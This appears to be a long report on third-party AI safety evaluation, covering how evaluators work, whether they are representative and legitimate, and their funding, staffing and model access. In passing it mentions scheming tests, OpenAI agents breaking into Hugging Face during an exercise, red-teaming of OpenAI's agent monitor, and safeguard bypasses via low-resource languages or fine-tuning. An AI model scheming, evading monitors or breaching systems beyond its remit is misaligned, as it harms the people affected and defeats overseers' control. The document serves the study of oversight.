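# Representativeness of AI safety evaluators and the legitimacy of their evaluations

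## What evaluators do, and what it means for them to be representative and legitimate

In third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence, people outside the company that built an AI model test the model or the company's safety practices. Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and for harmful behaviour, such as lying to users. Developers use the findings when deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Governments use them to learn what new models can do. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The pledge is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluation to large developers but does not require it.

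The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and their findings affect a very large number of people who had no part in choosing the evaluators. People who worry about this often conflate three concerns. The first is representativeness, which is whether evaluators resemble the people AI affects, or at least act in their interests. The second is independence, which is the freedom to choose methods, reach conclusions and publish them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources. The third is whether the results are correct.

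### From a risk to a published result

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues divide a safety evaluation into four steps. The evaluator selects a target (for example, whether a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon), makes it measurable ("operationalises" it), measures it, and judges the result against a standard of what is safe enough. They argue that every step involves a decision about what matters as well as a technical decision. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), describes the institute's own practice in more detail.

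Before an evaluation, someone has to choose which models and risks to test. The Institute picks models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and risks with the greatest potential for harm. These criteria led it to study chemical and biological misuse, cyber-attacks, autonomous action by AI systems, effects on individuals and society, and the strength of safeguards. This is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, but it is also a value judgement. Ranking risks by their worst case tends to put rare catastrophes above smaller, more frequent harms, and a person whose dialect a model mishandles every day might rank them differently.

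The evaluator then needs a risk model, an account of how a capability could lead to real harm. The model specifies who the imagined attacker is, such as a trained biologist or a beginner with an internet connection. The Institute adapts its prompts to the attacker, for instance by taking them from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems. A beginner may need help that would be useless to a biologist, so the choice of attacker determines much of what counts as dangerous.

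Nobody can directly observe "help with making a weapon". Weidinger and colleagues suggest measuring instead whether the model produces hazardous biological information, how much friction people meet when they try to use it maliciously, or how a resulting hazard might spread. Whoever picks the metric also decides how to weigh false alarms against misses, and therefore how to weigh one group's losses against another's. A false alarm delays the developer and may deprive honest biologists of a useful tool, while the losses from a miss fall on the victims of an attack.

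The Institute tests models with question sets, red teaming and "uplift" studies. A second AI model grades the answers to the question sets against rubrics that experts wrote. In red teaming, specialists deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Uplift studies compare people working with the model to people working with existing tools such as internet search. Someone has to decide how expert the comparison group is, how much time its members get and whether they have a reason to try hard. If the comparison group is very capable, the model will appear to add little.

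Time and access limit all of this. The Institute estimates that a light automated test and its report take one to two weeks, and that full red teaming or an uplift study takes several. It also wants a version of the model without the usual safety training, because a model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release. According to its own disclosure, reported by NPR, SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and had four days in the end. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Evaluators who run short of time must decide which questions to drop, and that decision is also a judgement about which harms are less urgent.

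The next step is to judge the result, because measurement alone cannot determine how much help is too much. The AI Security Institute wants to define in advance which results would cross a threshold, and sees a significant role for governments in setting thresholds. Weidinger and colleagues set a more demanding standard. They argue that a threshold is legitimate only if it comes from an adequate institution or process, such as an expert group, a democratic institution, or fair and inclusive deliberation centred on the people who may be affected. A committee of virologists would qualify as an expert group even if the public chose none of its members. The paper's ideal is an inclusive, participatory process for significant decisions, but this leaves open who prevails when the virologists and the participants disagree.

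Finally, someone decides what to publish. Developers usually summarise evaluations in a "system card", the report that accompanies a new model, while some evaluators publish their own reports in full. In notes on third-party risk assessment, Buck, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, asks whether a report's conclusion rests on facts that the report leaves out, which may be the developer's secrets or the assessor's own. He classes tests of dangerous capabilities by the AI Security Institute and by METR, an American nonprofit, as relying on the assessor's secrets. Evaluators have an obvious reason to keep a weapons test private, but readers then have to take more of the result on trust, so it matters whether they have reason to trust the evaluator.

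### The kinds of evaluator

State institutes include the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Their distinctive advantage is access to government knowledge of national security threats. Nonprofits such as METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research do much of the best-known work. Apollo has tested whether models scheme, meaning that they pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Commercial firms are also entering the field. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff are to work as embedded evaluators with access to Anthropic much like an employee's. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student, pointed out to NPR that academics also evaluate models, not necessarily as part of an evaluation organisation.

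Members of the public mostly take part in evaluations as raters or testers. They label a model's answers as harmful or harmless, try out a product in a user study, or serve as subjects in an uplift study. They generally follow instructions from someone who has already decided what to test and what counts as harm. They are also not necessarily representative of the public. Weidinger and colleagues mention annotator pools that skew young, female, educated and white, which matters if groups of raters disagree about what is harmful.

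Across all these kinds of organisation, Buck distinguishes assessors that generate facts, for example by running a model through hacking tasks, from those that analyse existing evidence, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. He thinks the two activities probably require quite different skills and finds it odd that people so often treat them as one. The distinction also matters for representation, because assessors that generate facts express their values mainly in their choice of tests, whereas those that analyse evidence have to judge whether the risk is acceptable given all the evidence, and to whom.

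### In what sense an evaluator could represent anyone

An evaluator who helps decide whether a model is fit for release acts on behalf of people who take no part in the decision. Political theorists have terms for this, most of which go back to Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out her distinctions, which apply reasonably well to evaluators.

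| Pitkin's term | What it concerns | For an evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorisation | How the representative came by the position | A government sets up an institute; a developer signs a contract; the founders of a nonprofit appoint themselves |
| Accountability | Whether the represented can obtain an explanation or impose a penalty | The evaluator publishes its methods and reasons; someone can remove it or cut it off |
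| Descriptive representation | Resemblance to the represented | Staff share the nationality, language, politics or experience of the people affected |
| Symbolic representation | Whether the represented accept the representative as standing for them | The people affected regard the evaluator as theirs |
| Substantive representation | Action in the interests of the represented | The tests cover the harms that fall on those people |

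Most evaluators do badly on the first two rows. Unelected representatives lack the prior authorisation and later accountability that elections are supposed to provide, a problem that *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* raises for self-appointed representatives in general. This is less true of a state institute, since voters in its country can remove the ministers above it, but people elsewhere can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two parts of accountability, giving an account of one's actions and being open to sanction. Evaluators can do plenty to account for their actions, but where anyone can sanction them, it tends to be the wrong people. A developer can decline to share its next model, while a user in Lagos or Lima can do nothing comparable.

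The last row matters most, and resemblance does not guarantee it. In the 1970s, the political scientist Irene Diamond studied New Hampshire's legislature, which had more women than any other state's, and found that most of those women did not see themselves as acting for women. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), the political theorist Jane Mansbridge accepted findings of this kind but argued that resemblance is still worth having under any of four conditions: distrust impairs communication between groups; a group's interests are still "uncrystallized"; others once considered the group unfit to rule; or its members see the political system as having little legitimacy.

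Distrust matters because people often speak more freely to those who share their experience. Mansbridge cites data showing that African American constituents were more likely to contact their representative if the representative was also African American, while a parallel study found no such effect for women. For evaluators, distrust should matter wherever a test depends on people saying what went wrong for them, as in interviews and user studies, but it has almost no bearing on an automated set of biology questions.

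Interests are uncrystallised when an issue is so new that parties and candidates have taken no position on it. In 1993 Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black member of the US Senate, noticed that a routine-looking amendment would renew a design patent featuring the Confederate flag. She objected and persuaded enough colleagues to reverse themselves. Many harms from AI are at this stage, and open-ended red teaming depends heavily on noticing them. By contrast, the interest in not dying of an engineered pandemic is highly crystallised, so the case for resemblance looks weaker there, though people may well differ over how much useful biology to give up for safety.

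Mansbridge's other two conditions concern benefits beyond better decisions. When members of a once-excluded group are among those who rule, it changes what everyone thinks it means to belong to that group, and it can make members feel that they were present at the decision. If a few rich countries supply all the evaluators of a global technology, that might reinforce an old message about who is fit to judge. Whether changing the evaluators changes anyone's trust is an empirical question.

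Mansbridge also separates deliberation, in which a body tries to understand a problem, from aggregation, in which it settles a conflict of interests. Deliberation in theory requires only one person who can voice each relevant perspective, although in practice a lone voice often goes unheard and cannot convey the disagreements within a group. Aggregation does not require representatives to resemble the people they represent, provided they are accountable to them. For example, a right-handed politician who fears losing the next election will vote for the interests of left-handers. But evaluators do not stand for election, so when they set a threshold that trades one group's losses against another's, they are aggregating without the accountability that would make resemblance unnecessary. This is a reason to want more representative evaluators, and at least as good a reason to have some accountable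 body set the threshold.

Descriptive representation also has drawbacks. It can encourage the idea that all members of a group think alike, and it can lead people to believe that someone is looking after their interests when nobody is. The usual worry is that it reduces competence, but that depends on how evaluators are chosen. Choosing them by lottery would plainly sacrifice expertise. Mansbridge argues that considering background when choosing among qualified people sacrifices very little expertise, as long as the reasons for a group's absence have nothing to do with ability. Visas, salaries and the location of the laboratories are all reasons unrelated to ability. The pool of qualified evaluators is small, however. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. The short-run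 loss of expertise may therefore not be trivial. Mansbridge preferred flexible arrangements to permanent quotas, and *Contingent Yes Revisited* (Mansbridge 2023) argues that the effort spent on descriptive representation should vary with the need for it.

### Two meanings of legitimacy

Calling an evaluator legitimate can mean that there are good reasons to accept its authority (normative legitimacy) or merely that people do accept it (perceived legitimacy). Much of the research on organisations follows the sociologist Mark Suchman's 1995 definition, which is of perceived legitimacy. It concerns whether people see an entity's actions as desirable, proper or appropriate within some socially constructed system of norms and beliefs. *Theorizing the Grey Area between Legitimacy and Illegitimacy* (Siraz et al., 2022) observes that scholars have mostly treated legitimacy as something an organisation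 either has or lacks. That seems wrong for evaluators, because developers may accept an evaluator that the wider public distrusts. An evaluator may also have one kind of legitimacy without the other, as when everyone trusts a careless evaluator with a famous name or nobody trusts a careful one.

The AI Security Institute writes that third-party evaluations will often have legitimacy because they are independent and free of conflicts of interest. Scholars of the European Union, who have long debated what entitles remote experts to govern, have identified other sources of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from the participation of the governed, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. Schmidt (2012), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between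 input and output is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation.

In the biological weapons test, input legitimacy depends on who had a say in choosing that danger and setting its threshold. Throughput legitimacy depends on how long the testing window is, whether conflicts of interest are declared and whether methods are published. Output legitimacy is harder to demonstrate, because if the evaluator clears the model and no attack follows, the test may have been sound or the absence of an attack may have been luck. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure such results are informative outside the test's specific settings. Since input legitimacy is also mostly missing, it is natural for evaluators to justify their work by pointing to good procedure. Yet Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*,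 argues that throughput is indispensable but cannot replace the other two. If she is right, an evaluator with a flawless conflict-of-interest policy would still need to explain why its idea of serious harm should prevail.

### Whether it matters who measures

The philosopher of science Helen Longino argued that the makeup of a research community affects the quality of its knowledge, which makes representation more than a matter of fairness and authority. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that scientists need background assumptions to treat an observation as evidence for a hypothesis, and that values can enter through those assumptions. If everyone in a field shares an assumption, nobody is likely to notice it. Critics who don't share it can point it out, and its holders must then defend it or drop it. Longino therefore treated objectivity as a property of communities that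 comes in degrees. It requires public venues for criticism, shared standards for judging that criticism, some equality of intellectual authority, and a community that changes its mind in response. An evaluation team with varied backgrounds would fail the last requirement if its members' objections never changed the test.

The opposing view is that the soundness of a measurement doesn't depend on who makes it. In a classic 1942 statement of this view, the sociologist Robert Merton described a norm of science that researchers should judge a claim without regard to the personal or social attributes of the person making it. Some AI evaluations fit this view very well. In a "capture the flag" task, an AI agent either finds the hidden piece of text in the target computer or does not. Anyone who tests the same model with the same settings should get about the same success rate, and if the rate varied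 with the tester's nationality, the test would be faulty.

Weidinger and colleagues describe an error that shows what each side gets right. Researchers had measured harmful stereotyping in language models through associations between pairs of words. Later researchers found that some of the pairs were innocuous, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". Repeating the measurement would never have exposed the problem, because the fault lay in an assumption about what the pairs meant, which supports Longino's point. But the critics only had to read carefully and did not have to be Norwegian, which supports Merton's. The remaining question is whether people of different backgrounds are in practice more likely to spot different bad assumptions, and philosophy cannot settle that. Either way, the argument for varied evaluators is strongest for choosing targets, defining harms and setting thresholds, and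 weakest for counting how many flags an agent captured.

An evaluator can be independent without being representative. CAISI has tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models for anyone to download, so the American agency needed no favours from the developer. But CAISI is an arm of the US government, and a great many of DeepSeek's users live in China and elsewhere. No one would pick its staff as a likeness of those users. (Its independence is also only from DeepSeek. It still answers to a government that has a stake in competition with China.)

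A panel can also be fully representative and have no independence. Suppose a developer randomly selects a thousand testers so that they match its users in nationality, language, age and politics. The developer pays them, writes the tasks, decides which answers count as harmful and keeps the right to withhold the results. The panel's ratings might be accurate, but if the developer leaves financial advice out of the tasks, the testers will have no chance to report ruinous advice.

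## Who the evaluators are and who pays them

A handful of small organisations do most of the outside testing of "frontier" models, the most capable at any given time. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research are in Berkeley, California, and a third, Transluce, is in San Francisco. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute are in London, and CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. All six are in Britain or the United States, while the models they test have users in most of the world.

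METR had about 30 people in the spring of 2026, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times profile syndicated in The Indian Express. CNBC (2026) reported that it had fewer than 50 full-time staff by October. The AI Security Institute is considerably larger than METR or Apollo, but the leading developers employ thousands. In a team of 50, each person is two per cent of the staff, so no single evaluator could mirror the world's population. It makes more sense to ask whether the field as a whole is missing important perspectives.

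Small evaluators can still have a lot of influence. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers March to June of that year, when METR assessed the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risks from automated research. It also released evaluation software that at least one government unit uses. According to its *Careers* page, METR contributed to the AEF-1 standard and helped propose the kind of safety policy that most major developers now have. Investors study its chart of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. A mistaken assumption shared by METR's staff could therefore end up in other people's standards and policies as well as in its own reports.

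### Where the money comes from

METR is clearly much richer than it was. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months. Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million, according to the tax filing that CNBC cites. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because donors may spread the $71 million over several years.

METR lists many of its supporters and what it receives from AI companies. A "token" in the table is a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes, and developers usually charge by the token.

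| What METR receives | From whom |
| --- | --- |
| Donations from foundations and funds | The Audacious Project, Pew Charitable Trusts, Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Sijbrandij Foundation and others; pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden; donors following the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations |
| Donations from individuals | People from the trading firm Jane Street; Dylan Field, Geoff Ralston and others |
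| Government money | The AI Security Institute; a contract to advise the European AI Office, which supplies a small part of METR's income |
| Free model access and tokens | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon |
| Money from AI companies | None |

Some of these donors have no particular tie to AI safety. The Audacious Project is a funding collective whose members include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Its other grantees that year included a team of forensic anthropologists in Argentina and the Great Barrier Reef Foundation. Longview and Effektiv Spenden are closer to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and has supported AI safety for many years. METR's donors are therefore more varied than people sometimes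 suppose, though they are still mostly wealthy Americans and their foundations.

METR, founded by Beth Barnes, who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, has tightened its rules on donations. Barnes once wrote in *Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. She gave this as an example of the conflicting incentives METR faced. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It still uses large amounts of free access to models, which Barnes also counted as a conflict. An evaluator that offends a company would find this access harder to replace than a donation, because only OpenAI can supply an unreleased OpenAI model.

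Other organisations in the field rely much more on a single donor. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks and measures trends in AI, has worked with METR on a test of whether agents can recreate complex programs. Its *Funders* page lists at least $34 million in grants from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, including $22.7 million for general support. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a grant-maker whose main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A donor this large can have influence by funding the kinds of work it finds important, without interfering with any result. Researchers who want to do other work have to look for money elsewhere.

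Donors may also have a stake in the companies being tested. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic indirectly support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the allegation without verifying it. Forbes had reported that the couple moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, and Moskovitz said he gets no personal benefit from the shares. METR's list of supporters names neither Coefficient Giving nor the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, but METR says the list is incomplete. The allegation remains unproven, but it points to a gap in rules like METR's. A ban on company money doesn't cover money from a foundation whose endowment grows when the company does well. Evaluators could close much of the gap by publishing every large donor's holdings in AI companies.

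Some evaluators are commercial businesses. Vals AI, a startup that tests how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will embed evaluators at Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for their work. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that direct payment is not the only worry, because an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report may stop getting work. That risk applies to any firm that wants repeat customers. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its August report on how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

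An Illinois law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The law guarantees demand for auditors, so more evaluators may soon have paying clients. But if each developer picks and pays its own auditor, auditors will still have a reason to please their clients.

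Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI. The institute helps fund METR and works with it as a partner, so agreement between the two is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected evaluators.

METR's president, Chris Painter, has described the organisation as accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. That may accurately describe whom METR's staff want to serve, but METR isn't accountable to the public in Pitkin's sense, because the public, unlike METR's donors and the developers that give it access, can't penalise it.

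### What is known about the staff

No census of evaluators' staff appears to exist. METR's website lists names and broad job categories, but not nationality, gender, education, politics or beliefs, and guessing these from names would be unreliable. So nobody can say with confidence what proportion of frontier evaluators are women, are conservatives, or grew up outside rich countries.

People often fill this gap with surveys of the AI safety field. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A survey of AI safety leaders in February 2026 has 59 published responses. MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, also provides figures on people entering the field.

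None of these is a survey of evaluators. Many alignment researchers work at AI companies or universities and have never tested a model for an outside organisation. A biologist who writes test questions for SecureBio, or a civil servant who sets priorities at a state institute, may not think of themselves as part of the AI safety field. Leaders are a poor guide to their staff, and trainees may go on to other work. The 2024 survey also predates much of the recent hiring.

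The samples are also small. If half the respondents to a survey hold some belief, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about nine percentage points either way for a random sample of 125 people, and about 13 for a sample of 59. But these samples aren't random, because nobody has a complete list of AI safety researchers to sample from. People who answer a survey that circulates among their friends and colleagues may be more attached to the community than those who ignore it, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. The surveys are a reasonable basis for guesses about the culture many evaluators come from, but they can't establish what staff at METR or Apollo believe, and they are even weaker evidence about staff at CAISI.

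Staff careers provide a little more evidence. One long-standing member of the AI safety community recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been around the field for four to eight years. Several had spent time at the same few organisations, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. METR's side replied that only two or three of its employees had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining.

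These claims are compatible, because someone can spend years attending the same events, doing summer fellowships and reading the same essays without ever having a full-time job in the field. The count of previous jobs is the right measure of whether METR deprives other safety organisations of experienced researchers. Recognising names is a looser measure, but it is more informative about homogeneity, because people pick up assumptions from friends and mentors as well as employers. The evidence is still only one person's recollection of one organisation's staff, and it doesn't account for the half whose names that person didn't recognise.

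METR's recent hires are similarly mixed. In spring 2026 it hired researchers from top PhD programmes, gave full-time jobs to some of its infrastructure contractors, and added operations and policy staff, including an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of a nonprofit. Some of these people may be new to AI safety, but strong PhD programmes and previous work for METR are both routes open to fairly few people.

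### How recruitment can become narrow

A field can recruit from a small circle without anyone intending to exclude others. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues describe an "epistemic community", a group that shares ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They trace it through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They study AI safety in general rather than evaluators, but the mechanism they propose would affect evaluators too.

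A student might read about AI risk on a forum and write a post that impresses an established researcher. The researcher supports the student's application for a fellowship (a short paid apprenticeship), which leads to a grant and then a job offer. Each person choosing along the way may be trying to pick the most promising candidate, but they are likely to see promise in people who already know the field's vocabulary and ask the questions that interest its researchers. They may never hear of someone who has spent ten years investigating how software fails hospital patients in Nairobi.

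Funders strengthen this effect if they support several of these stages, since a single view of what matters can then shape the training, the projects and the jobs. People also move between grant-makers and evaluators. METR has employed somebody who spent seven years at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR, and Ajeya Cotra joined METR from Open Philanthropy. Such moves are common in small fields and needn't be improper, but they make it likely that grant-makers and evaluators have similar ideas about which work is valuable.

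Forums widen recruitment in one respect, because anyone with an internet connection, even a teenager in a small town, can read the experts' arguments and join in. But the discussions are mostly in English and have their own jargon, and readers find them partly through friends. Much of the field's business takes place where only its own members are likely to look, as when Barnes appealed for donors on the Effective Altruism Forum.

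Physical proximity has a similar effect. METR shares a Berkeley coworking space with other AI safety groups, according to The Indian Express. The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, is one floor up. Working near one another lets researchers share methods and catch mistakes quickly, but the critics they meet there probably have much the same worries as they do.

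State institutes select staff differently, because people who work with secret information about weapons or cyber-attacks need security clearance. Governments usually make clearance depend on nationality, length of residence or both. This is hard to avoid where the work depends on secrets, but an institute could hire more widely for work that doesn't, such as studying emotional dependence on chatbots.

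METR's hiring process can include a coding screen, take-home tasks, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. The work tests give outsiders a chance to beat applicants with better connections. METR also pays for the tests and trials, subject to visa restrictions, and covers travel and helps new staff relocate, which makes it easier for people without savings to apply. However, a test can only reward the skills its designers thought to include. Hiring a programmer from Lagos who does well on METR's tests would add to the range of nationalities on its staff, but that programmer might well have the same idea of what makes a model dangerous as everyone else there.

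### The charge of homogeneity

Critics conclude that a small group of people with similar training, friends and worries decides which dangers the rest of the world hears about. This is more serious than a complaint about who gets good jobs because, if Longino is right about shared assumptions, evaluators who are alike could be careful and honest and still all make the same mistakes. METR's stated mission centres on catastrophic mistakes and the possibility that humanity loses control of AI, so people who think such outcomes unlikely, or other harms more pressing, will presumably be less keen to apply.

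The evidence supports part of the charge. The main evaluators are in two countries, several draw on overlapping networks, and former employees of AI companies have founded or run important ones. These former employees include Barnes and Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, an AI auditing institute that launched in January 2026. The charge is much weaker for nationality, gender and politics, because there is no census of evaluators and critics usually have to reason from surveys of other people.

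The field is very young, as its defenders often point out, so its present staff shouldn't be treated as permanent. METR only became independent in 2023, and an organisation that grows from 30 people to nearly 50 within a year can change its makeup quickly. But growth will only make the field more varied if the new people come from different places. Early staff influence who joins next, because they write the work tests, choose the research questions and interview applicants. The first few years may therefore be the easiest time to widen recruitment.

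A stronger defence is that people with the necessary skills are scarce. Testing whether an AI agent can evade its developer's monitoring takes unusual ability in software and machine learning, and people who have it can earn very high salaries at the companies that build the models. Business Standard reports that Barnes told Business Insider METR was struggling to hire enough researchers, and that the problem was talent rather than money. METR was then advertising salaries of up to $503,000. In her earlier forum post, Barnes wrote that fundraising constrained recruitment to some degree, so the main constraint seems to have changed. If METR can't fill its posts at those salaries, it is probably not turning away large numbers of qualified outsiders.

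AI companies also hire away experts who might have supplied other perspectives. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) lists economists and philosophers who left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of American professors in economics, philosophy or political science, and can see how the models work from the inside. An evaluator that wants to hire a philosopher or an economist may have to compete with both the salary and the access.

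A shortage of qualified people doesn't justify every similarity among evaluators, though. Which skills are relevant depends on what the evaluator has decided to test. A team that studies autonomous hacking needs security engineers, but one that studies medical advice in Swahili needs nurses who speak Swahili, and there are plenty of them. It would be circular to choose tests that only machine learning engineers can run and then cite the shortage of such engineers to explain why nobody else chooses the tests. And if money is no longer the main constraint, evaluators can spend some of it on training people, which takes longer than hiring them but doesn't require them to have the right connections already.

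Evaluators and others in the AI safety community also disagree about a great deal, including whether technical research is worth more than policy work, whether joining Anthropic helps or harms, and whether METR was a good use of talented people. But most of them take it for granted that advanced AI might escape human control and that preventing this is among the most important problems in the world. They may be right, but their disagreements about how to prevent a catastrophe do little to test the belief that preventing it deserves priority, which is the assumption an outsider would be most likely to question.

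Newer groups are trying to widen the field. Black in AI Safety and Ethics supports Black people who want to work in it, and regional organisations offer training and contacts to people far from Berkeley and London. These groups show that interest in AI safety extends beyond one social circle, but not that the makeup of evaluators has changed, since a newcomer may finish a course and still lack a visa, a salary or an introduction. If evaluators published figures on who applies to them, who passes their tests and who accepts an offer, researchers could tell whether people drop out for lack of interest, skill or opportunity. The remedy depends on the reason, since outreach can help people who have never heard of METR but not an applicant who passed every test and was refused a visa.

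## How evaluators are chosen and given access

The developer usually decides who gets access to a model for testing. Anyone with an account and some money can question a released model, but far fewer people can examine a model before release, look inside it, or ask the staff who trained it what went wrong. The people best placed to find a serious fault therefore come from very few organisations.

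### What each level of access lets an evaluator establish

An evaluator using the public interface types prompts and reads the answers, as a customer would. This is enough to show that a fault exists. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many faults that outsiders found in released models. For example, some safeguards fail when the user writes in a language with little training data, and customers can remove a model's safety training through the developer's own customisation service.

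Evaluators can't easily show through the public interface that a model lacks a fault. If they get no answer, they can't tell whether the model refused, a separate filter blocked the question or the website cut off the reply. The developer may also change or withdraw the model during a study.

Some evaluators get a version of the model with its safety training or filters weakened, so they can measure abilities that the safeguards would hide. If skilled biologists can't get useful weapons advice from that version, a beginner using the public one will probably fail too. But evaluators testing the safeguards themselves need them switched on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, therefore suggests using different versions for the two kinds of test.

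Early access refers to when evaluators see a model, not how much of it they can examine. Evaluators who see a model before release can still influence whether and how the company releases it, while those who see it later can only warn people already using it. Even early access can come too late, since a model can cause harm before it is released. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity exercise, not while serving customers. Some evaluators therefore also want to examine models during training and internal use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

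Access to a model's internals can mean access to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the scores it assigns to each possible next token, or "checkpoints", copies saved at successive points in training. With checkpoints, an evaluator can find out when a bad behaviour appeared and perhaps what in the training rewarded it. Evaluators need the weights to test what a thief could do with them, since the thief would have full control of the model. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download, and Longpre and colleagues thought this was one reason so much outside research concentrated on Meta's models. Researchers could attack Llama on their own computers without fear of losing an account.

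To check whether a company follows its own safety rules, an evaluator needs documents, incident records and people to question, because prompting a model cannot reveal this. Limited access of this kind can leave large gaps. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks from automated research relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how its staff use models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic and tried to indicate where it affected METR's conclusions. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

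Evaluators with fuller access can find problems that nobody could find from outside. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour, and they found several new vulnerabilities. METR published the results in October 2026. OpenAI's customers never interact with that system, so even a large and varied group of public testers would have missed these vulnerabilities.

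This depth of access is new. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023, but the blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported that it seemed to have had no special access after that. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had never meant to claim it had audited anything, and that a larger role would depend partly on whether companies or governments gave it access. State institutes rely on agreements too. In August 2024, the American institute that later became CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI also agreed to let the nonprofit METR test GPT-5.6 Sol early and to give SecureBio, another nonprofit, its four days with Astra.

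### Applying to a researcher access programme

Most outside researchers have no such agreement, but they can apply to a researcher access programme, which usually provides free credits for the API, the interface through which software sends prompts to a model. The terms below come from Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and the programme description on OpenAI's application site.

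| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can apply | AI safety and alignment researchers in countries where Claude is available | Researchers with an active academic or research affiliation, and nonprofits that do research, in supported countries |
| Topics | AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Alignment, misuse, fairness, effects on society and others; suggestions welcome |
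| Review | First Monday of each month | March, June, September and December |
| Award | $1,000 in credits, rarely more | Up to $1,000 in credits |
| After a refusal | No reply and no reasons | An email after the review |
| Models | Standard public models | Publicly available models |
| Red teaming | Usage Policy applies in full | Usage policies apply; researchers can appeal against a suspension |
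| More credits | An updated application | A new application; unused credits expire after 12 months |

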